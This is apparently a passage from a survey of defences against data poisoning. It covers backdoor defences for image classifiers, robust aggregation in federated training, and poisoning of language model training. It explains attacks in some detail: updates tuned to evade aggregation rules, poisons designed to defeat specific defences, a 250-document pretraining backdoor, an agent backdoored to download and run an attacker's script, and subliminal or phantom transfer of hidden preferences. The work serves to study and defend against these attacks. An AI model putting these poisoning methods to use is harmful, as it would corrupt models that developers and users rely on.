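A defender can also try to keep the network from learning the trigger at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, observed that ordinary training gathers the poisoned images into a cluster of their own inside the network. They blamed this on training the whole network with labels, because the shared false label encourages the network to treat these images alike. Their method, decoupled training, brings in the labels later:

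1. Remove all labels and train most of the network to give similar internal representations to differently distorted copies of the same image.
2. Freeze that part and train only the final layers, using all the labels.
3. Keep the labels of the half of the examples with the lowest loss, remove the other labels and train the whole network on both halves.

In step 1, nothing connects the trigger to a class, and the distortions tend to damage the trigger. An image of a cat stamped with the trigger and labelled "dog" therefore ends up among other cats. Its label differs from theirs, so it has a high loss in step 2 and usually loses its label in step 3. The method needs no trusted labels from outside the dataset.

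On CIFAR-10, decoupled training cut the success rates of three attacks with false labels from at least 98% to at most 1.7%. Accuracy fell from about 94–95% to 91–92%. When Huang and colleagues used labels in step 1, the attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time, so most of the protection comes from learning the features without labels.

Clean-label poison is harder to catch this way. A dog photo with a trigger and the correct label "dog" resembles other dog photos, so it probably has a low loss and keeps its label. Huang and colleagues stopped one such attack almost completely. But when Zhu and colleagues tested two newer clean-label attacks on a similar network, the attacks succeeded 74% and 87% of the time despite the defence. In another of their tests, decoupled training took 13 times as long as ordinary training.

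### When a low loss is suspicious

ABL treats a low early loss as a sign of poison, while decoupled training and trimmed-loss training treat a low loss as a sign that an example is clean. Either can be right, because the loss on a poisoned example depends on whether the model has already learned what the poisons have in common.

A variation on the earlier example with a common group and a rare group shows this. Suppose the clean data consist of 20 equally common patterns, the poisons all share one trigger, and the model has a separate parameter for each pattern and for the trigger. With a step size of 0.1, each step again shrinks a group's error in proportion to its share of the data. If 10% of the data is poison, after 200 steps the error falls to 13% of its starting value on the poison and 41% on each clean pattern. If only 1% is poison, the error falls to 82% on the poison and 37% on each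 clean pattern, so the poison has the higher loss.

Real triggers are also simpler than most clean patterns, so a network can learn them early even when they are scarce. With 1% of examples poisoned, ABL still kept the success rates of six attacks below 14%. Once the network has learned the trigger, trimming the highest-loss examples would remove difficult clean images and keep the poisoned ones.

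Unlike backdoored examples, scattered labelling errors share no pattern. A network can only memorise them one by one, which usually happens late, so a high early loss is a good reason to suspect an example. ABL would probably isolate easy, correctly labelled examples from such a dataset and unlearn those instead. Shen and Sanghavi's trimming stopped some backdoors, but the attacks used only 250 poisons, and Li and colleagues point out that they were a simple type. In decoupled training, a low loss is a safer sign that an example is clean, because the frozen features make the trigger hard to learn.

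### Poisons with isolated gradients

For some targeted attacks, neither high nor low loss identifies the poisons. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied clean-label attacks such as Witches' Brew, in which the poisons' gradients resemble the target photo's. They searched for the smallest subset of poisons sufficient for the attack to succeed. For networks trained from scratch, it contained about 8% of the 500 poisons. Small pixel changes could not bring the gradients of most of the others close enough to the target's.

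The effective poisons did not have the highest losses in their class. They did, however, become isolated during training. Each started from a different photo and moved towards the target's gradient along its own path, so its gradient resembled neither those of its class nor those of the other effective poisons. The researchers' defence, EPIC, looks for this isolation:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 passes.
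2. In each class, choose a set of representative examples so that every other example's gradient is close to one of theirs. Across all classes, the representatives make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign every other example to its nearest representative.
4. Permanently drop each representative that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Train for a few more passes and repeat from step 2.

EPIC saves computation by comparing only the gradients at the input to the network's last layer. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, it cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. Training took at most about 40% longer than without a defence. EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also matches gradients, cutting its success rate from 79% to 12%.

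The loss of accuracy is unsurprising, since an unusual clean photo can also have an isolated gradient. EPIC assumes that effective poisons have isolated gradients, which is nearly the opposite of Sever's assumption that poisons' gradients point the same way. An attacker could therefore try to group the effective poisons. In principle, adding a near-copy of each one might be enough, because EPIC would assign one copy to the other and neither would be isolated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that clustered poisons could defeat EPIC. They argue that giving poisons similar gradients throughout training would require too much computation, but they did not test such an attack.

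### Triggers that are harder to learn

ABL assumes that the trigger is easier to learn than the real task and that the poisons are alike, usually with a single target class. An attacker can make the backdoor harder to learn by making each false label depend on the image's true class. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. They stamped the same white square on CIFAR-10 images, but a stamped cat might be labelled a truck and a stamped ship a bird. To fit these poisons, the network has to recognise both the square and what the picture shows. The backdoor is then no longer clearly easier to learn than the real task, and they found ABL ineffective against it.

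They also tested a related training defence called the Victim and the Beneficiary. With 5% poison, the attack's success rate under this defence depended strongly on the number of target classes:

| Target classes | Attack success with the defence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 8 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 85.4% |

Using more target classes weakens the backdoor. With only 0.2% poison and no defence, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with one target class but 44% with ten. Wang and colleagues recovered some of this loss by sending similar classes, such as cats and dogs, to the same distant target. This raised success rates by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 14 to 16 points on two datasets with more classes.

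Another group of defences assumes that the network's internal representations of poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that this holds for many existing attacks, then designed attacks to prevent it. The attacker needs no control over training and prepares the data as follows:

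1. Stamp triggers on images from every class.
2. Give some of them the target label and leave the correct labels on the rest.
3. Use weakened triggers, with different parts of the full pattern on different images.
4. Save the full trigger for the attack on the finished model.

The correctly labelled images force the network to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture instead of relying on the trigger alone, which mixes the representations of poisoned and clean images. Varying the triggers scatters the poisons further. These measures also weaken the backdoor, but the full trigger is strong enough to make up for it. Qi and colleagues report that the attacks got past clustering-based filters while keeping a high success rate and barely affecting ordinary accuracy.

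These attacks were not designed to evade ABL, but the correctly labelled images should also slow the early drop in loss. Suppose half the stamped images keep their correct labels. A network that used only the trigger could do no better than give the target label a probability of 50%. Its loss on the falsely labelled images would then be 0.69, above ABL's threshold of 0.5.

Results for an attack called Dynamic are consistent with this. Dynamic gives each image its own trigger and includes stamped images with correct labels. Li and colleagues found that it succeeded against ABL 18% of the time, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests on a larger network, it succeeded 94% of the time. The individual triggers may account for part of this, since they too make the backdoor harder to learn.

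### A decoy branch for the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues give the network an easy place to learn the backdoor, then remove it. They add a shallow branch that runs alongside the main network, from the input straight to the final classifier. In their tests, this branch picked up triggers sooner than the main network but was worse at the real task. The defence works as follows:

1. Train both branches together for one pass, combining their predictions.
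2. Continue training with extra loss terms that push the two branches towards different internal representations and different predictions, and keep the decoy on the course it has already taken.
3. For each example, give more weight to the branch that is less certain of its prediction. This lets the main network learn easy clean examples that the decoy learned first.
4. Delete the decoy after training.

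Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, training with the decoy reduced the average attack success rate from 94.5% to 0.4%, and accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. In the same tests, the average success rate was 28% with ABL and 21% with decoupled training. In a separate test, training with the decoy took about a quarter longer than ordinary training. Average accuracy on nine rare classes of traffic sign hardly changed, although three of them lost five to seven points. The average probably held up because the small decoy could not learn these classes, so the main network learned them instead.

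However, how well the defence works depends heavily on its design. When Zhu and colleagues used a decoy with two blocks of layers for a small network, WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, succeeded 1.3% of the time. It succeeded more than 80% of the time when the decoy had one block or three, or when they removed any one of the four extra loss terms. They suggest adjusting the decoy for new attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate to guide those adjustments.

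They also tested an adaptive attack that makes the poison harder to learn early. The attacker had all the clean data and knew the network's design. While training a substitute network, the attacker repeatedly changed each poisoned image by up to 8 levels per pixel value to keep that network uncertain about it. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 99.99% to 0% and raised accuracy from 88.23% to 94.49%.

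This shows that the defence stopped one particular set of optimised poisons, but not that the decoy can capture a trigger that is slow to learn. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to triggers that became less effective when a new network started from different random parameters. If so, the attack might also have failed against a new network without a decoy. The figures also seem to come from different kinds of training. Undefended networks of this type reached about 94% accuracy in the other tests, so 88.23% is probably the accuracy of the attacker's substitute, which trained for only 10 passes instead of 200. The comparison lacks an ordinary network trained from scratch on the finished poison.

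Another adaptive attack tried to keep the decoy from learning the trigger and succeeded 0.01% of the time. A further one tried to make poisoned images look clean inside the network and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues explain both results in the same way, and Huang and colleagues had offered a similar explanation when the success rate of an adaptive attack on decoupled training fell from 99.7% to 1.0%. Witches' Brew showed that poison can survive retraining. A stronger test would optimise the poison against many networks at different stages of training, as MetaPoison does.

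### Forecasting, where the losses merge

The early gap in loss may also be specific to classification. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that forecast several related series, such as readings from many traffic sensors. The attacker replaces a short stretch of some series with a trigger and replaces the values that follow with a chosen pattern. When the trigger appears in live data, the model forecasts that pattern.

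Nguyen and colleagues found that ABL gave practically no net benefit on traffic data. It scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on their scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no net gain. In their tests, the losses on poisoned and clean examples became similar within a few passes. They suggest this happens because the model predicts continuous values instead of choosing a class, and because the training examples are overlapping stretches of the same series, so one poisoned stretch affects many of them.

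Their defence, TimeGuard, uses the similarity of the poisons instead. It judges each series separately, because an attacker often poisons only some of them:

1. Train a second model to reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker designed the link between trigger and pattern to work forwards, so poisoned stretches should be harder to reconstruct.
2. Start with a trusted set of stretches that this model reconstructs well and that differ from their nearest neighbours.
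3. Train the forecasting model on the trusted set.
4. Expand the set to as much as half of the data, choosing stretches with a low loss from among those that are unlike their neighbours.

TimeGuard therefore accepts a low-loss example as clean only if it is also unlike the others. Against BackTime, a strong attack on forecasting models, it scored 0.81 on the traffic data, and its error on clean data was only 2.5% higher than without a defence. Selecting new examples by loss alone reduced the score to 0.59.

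Nguyen and colleagues then designed an adaptive version of BackTime whose poisons were less alike and easier to reconstruct backwards. Against it, TimeGuard's score fell from 0.81 to 0.74. Unlike the tests of the decoy, this one included undefended models trained on the adaptive poison. Their forecasts on triggered inputs were on average 15.3 units from the attacker's pattern, compared with 14.2 under the original attack, so the new poison still worked but was slightly weaker. With TimeGuard, the distance rose to 30.6.

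## Combining updates from participants who may be dishonest

The defences so far assume that one party holds all the data and runs the training. In federated training, the data stay with many participants, such as phones, banks or hospitals, and a server combines their work. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) cites hospitals that trained a tumour-mapping model this way, with accuracy close to that of pooled data. Each round works as follows:

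1. The server sends the current model to n participants.
2. Each participant computes a gradient on their own data, or trains for several steps, and sends back the resulting update.
3. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

The server never receives the training examples. A dishonest participant can poison their own data, or ignore the data and send any numbers they like. Researchers call the second method model poisoning or update poisoning, and use the term "Byzantine" for participants who may send anything.

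Suppose four honest participants send 2, 3, 4 and 7 as the update for one parameter, which average 4. A fifth, dishonest participant who sends 84 raises the average to 20, and can make the average any number A by sending 5A − 16. Giving participants different fixed weights does not prevent this, because a dishonest participant can make up for a small weight by sending a larger number.

### Replacing the average

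The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. For 2, 3, 4, 7 and 84, it is 4.

The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of dishonest participants the server prepares for. For example, if f = 1 and the values left after trimming are 3, 4 and 7, the result is (3 + 4 + 7)/3, or about 4.7.

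Krum chooses one participant's whole update. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. Here n − f − 2 is 2, so the scores are 5 for the number 2, 2 for 3, 5 for 4, 25 for 7 and 12,329 for 84, and Krum returns 3.

Krum measures distance over all parameters at once, so it can accept an update with a large change to one of them. Suppose a model has a million parameters and each honest update scatters around the average with a standard deviation of 1 per parameter. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about two million. A dishonest update can differ from the average by almost 1,000 in one parameter, match it in all the others, and still be as close to the honest updates as they are to one another.

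Bulyan closes this gap by combining two rules. It runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update to a shortlist, until the shortlist holds n − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f shortlisted values nearest to the median.

The table shows how many dishonest participants each rule can tolerate, using the limits listed by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*.

| Rule | Result on 2, 3, 4, 7, 84 | Requirement | Most dishonest participants among 50 |
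|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20 | f = 0 | 0 |
| Median | 4 | n > 2f + 1 | 24 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.7 | n > 2f + 1 | 24 |
| Krum | 3 | n > 2f + 2 | 23 |
| Bulyan | Needs at least 7 participants | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 11 |

All four replacement rules need an honest majority. If half the participants push towards one model and half towards another, the server is in the same position as the learner with equal numbers of bird photos labelled A and B. A majority of accounts also may not represent a majority of people. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) notes that Facebook reported removing around six billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

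The usual guarantees also assume that honest updates come from one distribution and that their spread is small compared with the true gradient. Suppose the honest updates for a parameter average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. A rule that gets within 0.2 of that average is statistically accurate, but it could return −0.1 and move the parameter the wrong way. This problem tends to grow during training, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise from small batches remains.

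### Hiding inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. For each parameter, the dishonest participants all send the same value, z standard deviations from the honest average. If everyone's data come from the same distribution, the dishonest participants can estimate the average and standard deviation from their own data, without seeing any honest update.

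The attackers want their shared value to become the median. For that, they need s honest participants to lie even further out, so that together they form a majority:

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

z = Φ⁻¹((n − f − s)/(n − f))

The brackets mean rounding down, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With 50 participants, of whom 24 are dishonest, s is 26 − 24 = 2. Two of the 26 honest values must fall beyond the shifted value, so z = Φ⁻¹(24/26), or about 1.43. Sorted from lowest to highest, the values are then typically two honest, 24 dishonest and 24 honest, so the median is the dishonest value. If the honest average is half a standard deviation above zero, the attackers can pull the median to 0.93 standard deviations below zero and reverse the step.

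The first version of the paper used (n − s)/n as the probability, which gives z = 1.75. Only about one of the 26 honest participants would lie further out than that. The formula above uses a correction from the peer reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published, and Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent formula.

Baruch and colleagues tested an attack on CIFAR-10 with far fewer dishonest participants, about 20% of 51, who shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack caused a relative reduction of 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with the trimmed mean and 28% with a plain average.

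Krum did worst because it usually chose a dishonest update. The network had about a million parameters, so a shift of one standard deviation in each puts a dishonest update about as far from an honest one as two honest updates are from each other. But the dishonest updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero. With ten dishonest participants, Krum adds up 39 squared distances for each update, which total about 78 million for an honest update and 60 million for a dishonest one.

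With ten dishonest participants out of 51, the formula allows a shift of only about 0.3 standard deviations, so the attackers in this test did not control the median, but they still did serious damage. The plain average held up best because it diluted the shift to about 0.2 standard deviations. However, if a server returns to averaging, a single participant can again control the result by sending a huge number.

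Small shifts can also plant a backdoor. Twelve of the 51 participants trained on images with a white square in the corner and kept their updates within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 81% of the time with the trimmed mean, 84% with Bulyan and 95% with Krum, but only 7% with a plain average. Ordinary accuracy fell to between 52% and 56% with the first three rules. In a separate test on handwritten digits with larger shifts, the backdoor also worked every time against the plain average.

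### Using earlier rounds

Dishonest participants can bias each round's update by too little to notice, and these biases can add up over thousands of rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this attack defeats every rule that uses only the current round's updates, including the four above. Even on a bowl-shaped loss, and however long training runs, the remaining error is at least on the order of the dishonest share of participants times the variance of the honest gradients.

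Their remedy is momentum, a running average that each participant computes before sending anything:

new momentum = (1 − β) · current gradient + β · previous momentum

With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. Random noise largely cancels, so the standard deviation among honest participants' gradients falls by a factor of about three, but a steady push from attackers remains. A shift of 1.43 standard deviations before averaging becomes about 4.5 afterwards, so attackers who want to stay hidden have to make it smaller.

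They also proposed a new rule, centred clipping. The server measures how far each update lies from the previous round's result, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to exactly τ, and adds the average difference to the previous result. Suppose the previous result was 4 and τ is 5. The updates 2, 3, 4, 7 and 84 differ from 4 by −2, −1, 0, 3 and 80. Clipping reduces the 80 to 5, so the average difference is 1 and the new result is 5. As with clipping in DP-SGD, every participant keeps some influence, but none can move the result by more than τ/n, where n is the number of participants.

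In tests on CIFAR-10, usually with five dishonest participants among 25, momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% dishonest participants. Momentum also relies on the same participants being dishonest throughout. If the attacker can take over different participants each round, the negative result applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance.

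### Honest participants with unusual data

Momentum removes noise from each participant's gradients, but not real differences between participants' data. Suppose eleven participants are all honest, and six send 1 while five send −1. The average is about 0.09, but the median and Krum both return 1, the same value they would return without the five who sent −1.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), by the same three researchers, studies this problem. In one test, 20 honest participants held different handwritten digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. Taking the median of their updates produced a model with only 80% accuracy, even with no attacker, because it had learned only the two or three most common digits.

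An attacker can create such an imbalance where none exists. In the mimic attack, all the dishonest participants copy one honest participant's updates, so that participant's data count several times over. Because the copies are identical to the original, no filter can tell them apart by their content.

The remedy, bucketing, adds a step before any of these rules:

1. Shuffle the updates and divide them into groups of s, where s is now the group size.
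2. Average the updates in each group.
3. Apply the median, Krum or another rule to the group averages.

In the example with 1 and −1, a pair with one of each averages to 0, which is much nearer to the true average. The table gives percentage accuracy on digits, with unevenly distributed data and groups of two. The mimic attack used five dishonest participants out of 25. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

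| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing can increase the share of corrupted inputs, because one dishonest participant can corrupt a whole group. Five dishonest participants among 25 can corrupt five of 13 groups, raising the share from 20% to 38%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky shuffle can group participants with similar data, so bucketing can't guarantee smaller differences between group averages in any given round. The paper's alternative, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours, estimated the average of the honest updates more accurately in tests.

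Some error remains whatever the rule. Let q be the share of dishonest participants and ζ the typical distance between one honest participant's true gradient and the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient below the order of

q · ζ²

With q = 20% and ζ = 1, the remaining gradient has a length of about 0.45, ignoring constants. More rounds or more data per participant would not reduce it. An odd update may come from an attacker or from the only hospital that treats a rare disease, and the server cannot distinguish the two.

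The error can vanish if honest participants increasingly agree as training proceeds, which happens when one large network can fit everybody's data. The proof requires their disagreement to be small relative to the average gradient at every point. With 10% dishonest participants and the constant proved for centred clipping, the disagreement must be below 0.7% of the average gradient's length. Real participants would rarely meet that condition, though the researchers did not try to optimise the constant. And no network can fit everybody's data if honest people give the same input different labels. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of deciding which words are abusive, where discarding outliers would mean ignoring the views of minorities.

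### How the rules compare

Researchers usually test a new rule against a few attacks they choose themselves. Zhang and colleagues instead ran 17 defences against 15 attacks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent under eight update-poisoning attacks, with one gradient step per round. "Even" means all participants had the same mix of classes.

| Rule | Digits, even | Digits, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
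|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Bulyan | 69.8 | 44.6 | 64.5 | 43.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.2 | 46.8 | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 52.1 | 26.4 | 41.1 | 24.2 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

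When data was distributed unevenly among participants, Krum and Bulyan did worse than the plain average. Only FLTrust kept high accuracy on unevenly distributed digit data. It assumes that the server has a small clean dataset of its own, rather than that most participants are honest. The server computes an update from that dataset and gives more weight to participants whose updates point the same way. DnC filters updates much as Sever filters examples.

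The poor results for bucketing and centred clipping conflict with the earlier tests. Zhang and colleagues combined bucketing with Krum, the rule that did worst with it in those tests, and corrupted groups may have raised the dishonest share above what Krum can tolerate. Centred clipping needs a radius that suits the spread of the updates, so a poorly chosen radius could explain its results. Many rules did better when participants trained for several steps before sending an update. With CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among participants, this raised Bulyan's accuracy from 43% to 71%.

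A separate test on digits used 50 participants and varied the number who were dishonest from 5 to 24, which is one more than Krum's limit. Averaged over even and uneven data, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum, but only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC.

The attack from *A Little Is Enough* barely affected accuracy on evenly split CIFAR-10, where the average over all defences was 74.4% with the attack and 74.7% without. Zhang and colleagues set z by the formula and attribute the weak result to the small shifts this produced. With 10 dishonest participants out of 50, for example, the formula gives a z of only 0.25. But on unevenly split digits, the same attack cut average accuracy from 94% to 32%.

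### Attackers who can change only their data

Many attackers can't send arbitrary updates. Someone who posts fake reviews, for example, supplies only data, and the company's own computers calculate the gradients. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that update poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because a participant can always train on poisoned data and send the result. Data poisoning therefore seems weaker.

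Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it is equally strong. In their setting, each participant has a personal model, and a penalty ties all the personal models to a shared one. An attacker can turn an update attack into a dataset as follows:

1. Find the constant update that would hold the shared model at the attacker's target.
2. Find a personal model that would produce that update if the participant honestly preferred it.
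3. Label enough inputs with that personal model for training to recover it.

The theorem requires convex losses and an update attack that converges to a constant. It also requires that any participant who supplies enough consistent data gets the personal model they prefer, whatever the others do. Linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest participants had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, and steered it towards doing so with only 2,000 invented examples.

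The theorem does not limit how many examples the attacker needs or how strange they look. For linear regression, one example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of participants and its label in proportion to the square of that number. A simple outlier test might therefore catch it. With examples of ordinary size, the attacker would need on the order of a million of them against 1,000 participants, so capping the number of examples per participant could make the attack much harder.

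The theorem mostly does not apply to deep networks, partly because swapping neurons changes the parameters without changing the function, so a participant's data do not determine a single preferred model. The argument still applies to training only the last layer, provided the attacker can create inputs that produce a chosen internal representation.

Limiting each participant's influence on the shared model also helps. The update attack on digits succeeded when the penalty grew with the squared distance between a personal model and the shared one, which puts no limit on a distant model's influence. The attack failed when the penalty grew with the unsquared distance, which caps that influence much as clipping does.

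In Zhang and colleagues' tests on deep networks, backdoor attacks that only added triggers and false labels to the attackers' own images succeeded 74% of the time on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences. The rules that best preserved accuracy under update poisoning were not the best at stopping backdoors. Across seven targeted attacks, some of which also manipulated the updates, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 9% with Krum and 11% with Bulyan, but 46% with FLTrust and 55% with the median.

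## Defences in language model training

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from web pages that nobody has checked. They then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Hardly anyone controls a fifth of the web, although dishonest participants may make up a fifth of a federated system. Researchers studying poisoned pretraining used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is far more text than most attackers could plant, so growing datasets seemed to make poisoning harder.

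### How many documents a backdoor takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

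The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount of data and 0.00016% for the largest model. If the attack had required the same share of the training text in both models, the largest would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents.

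Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The earlier example in which a trigger has its own parameter suggests why the number of poisoned documents matters. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't undo changes to its parameter. Each step shrinks the error on the poison in proportion to the poison's share of the data. With a step size of 0.1 and 1% poison, the error falls to 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. In a dataset ten times as large, the same poison makes up only 0.1%, but one pass takes ten times as many steps, so the error again falls to 37%.

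A guarantee stated as a share of the training data therefore offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose a training method provably limits the damage from poison that makes up at most 0.001% of the data. The 250 poisoned documents exceed that limit for the 600-million-parameter model and fall well below it for the largest model, yet the backdoor works in both. The guarantee can still hold, because guarantees such as Sever's don't rule out backdoors.

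Guarantees that cover a fixed number of poisoned examples fit this threat better, but 250 is a large number for them. A vote certificate against 250 insertions requires at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agree. DP-SGD would need an ε_DP of about 0.004 to keep 250 poisoned examples from multiplying the probability of an outcome by more than 2.7, even ignoring δ.

Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German, in models much smaller than today's largest. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning, though further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far training has progressed.

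A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned data trained the models to download and run an attacker's script when a certain kind of file path appeared. With 0.1% poison, the smallest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts, the middle one on 52% and the largest on 93%. When the trigger was a rare string instead of a file path, the largest did so on only 10.5%.

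This attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes responded to the trigger when poison made up only 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the data matters for complex behaviour.

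Poison without a trigger may fade more easily during fine-tuning than poison with one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models pretrained with planted comments that favoured one of two things being compared. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can correct a general bias, but it has little effect on a model's reaction to a trigger that never appears in those conversations.

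### Clean data that strengthens poison

Adding clean data can make a backdoor appear. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model fine-tuned on another model's output can pick up that model's habits even when the output seems unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

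A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, which reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to under 5%. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never anyone else. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not make the model answer in German.

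The same thing happened in a small image classifier with no subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without that patch. When they added the patch to test images of those four digits, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

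The poisoned examples alone don't establish what triggers the unwanted behaviour, because every poisoned list contains both the name Michael and a request for numbers. Training tends to link the behaviour to the request, which is the larger part of the example, so the behaviour doesn't appear when Michael asks about something else. Clean lists contain requests for numbers without the behaviour, so training on them as well links the behaviour to the name.

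Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. With k poisoned and n clean examples, the share of the behaviour that appears after the trigger is

1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qn))

The value of q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. For a = 50, c = 1,500 and k = 5,000, the formula gives 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching examples. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not a test of the model.

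A worst-case bound can still improve as ε falls, but a particular set of poisons may have more effect. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with other data.

Most of the experiments fine-tuned two small language models by training adapters, which are small add-on modules. The poisoning worked only when the clean data resembled the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. Even with 100,000 matching clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned lists to make Qwen3-8B answer in German.

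Another model never answered the trigger in German when it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. This is not a dependable defence, because in a test with old-fashioned bird names, a model trained with plain descent still adopted a 19th-century persona, and did so even without the trigger.

### Poison with nothing to filter out

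In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a form of subliminal learning that works between different model families. They told one model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, but models fine-tuned on them often named the target when asked for their favourite leader, country or religion.

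The researchers tested eleven data-level defences, including a control that removed a random 10% of the examples. None stopped the attack for all four main targets. The table shows how often two fine-tuned models named the target.

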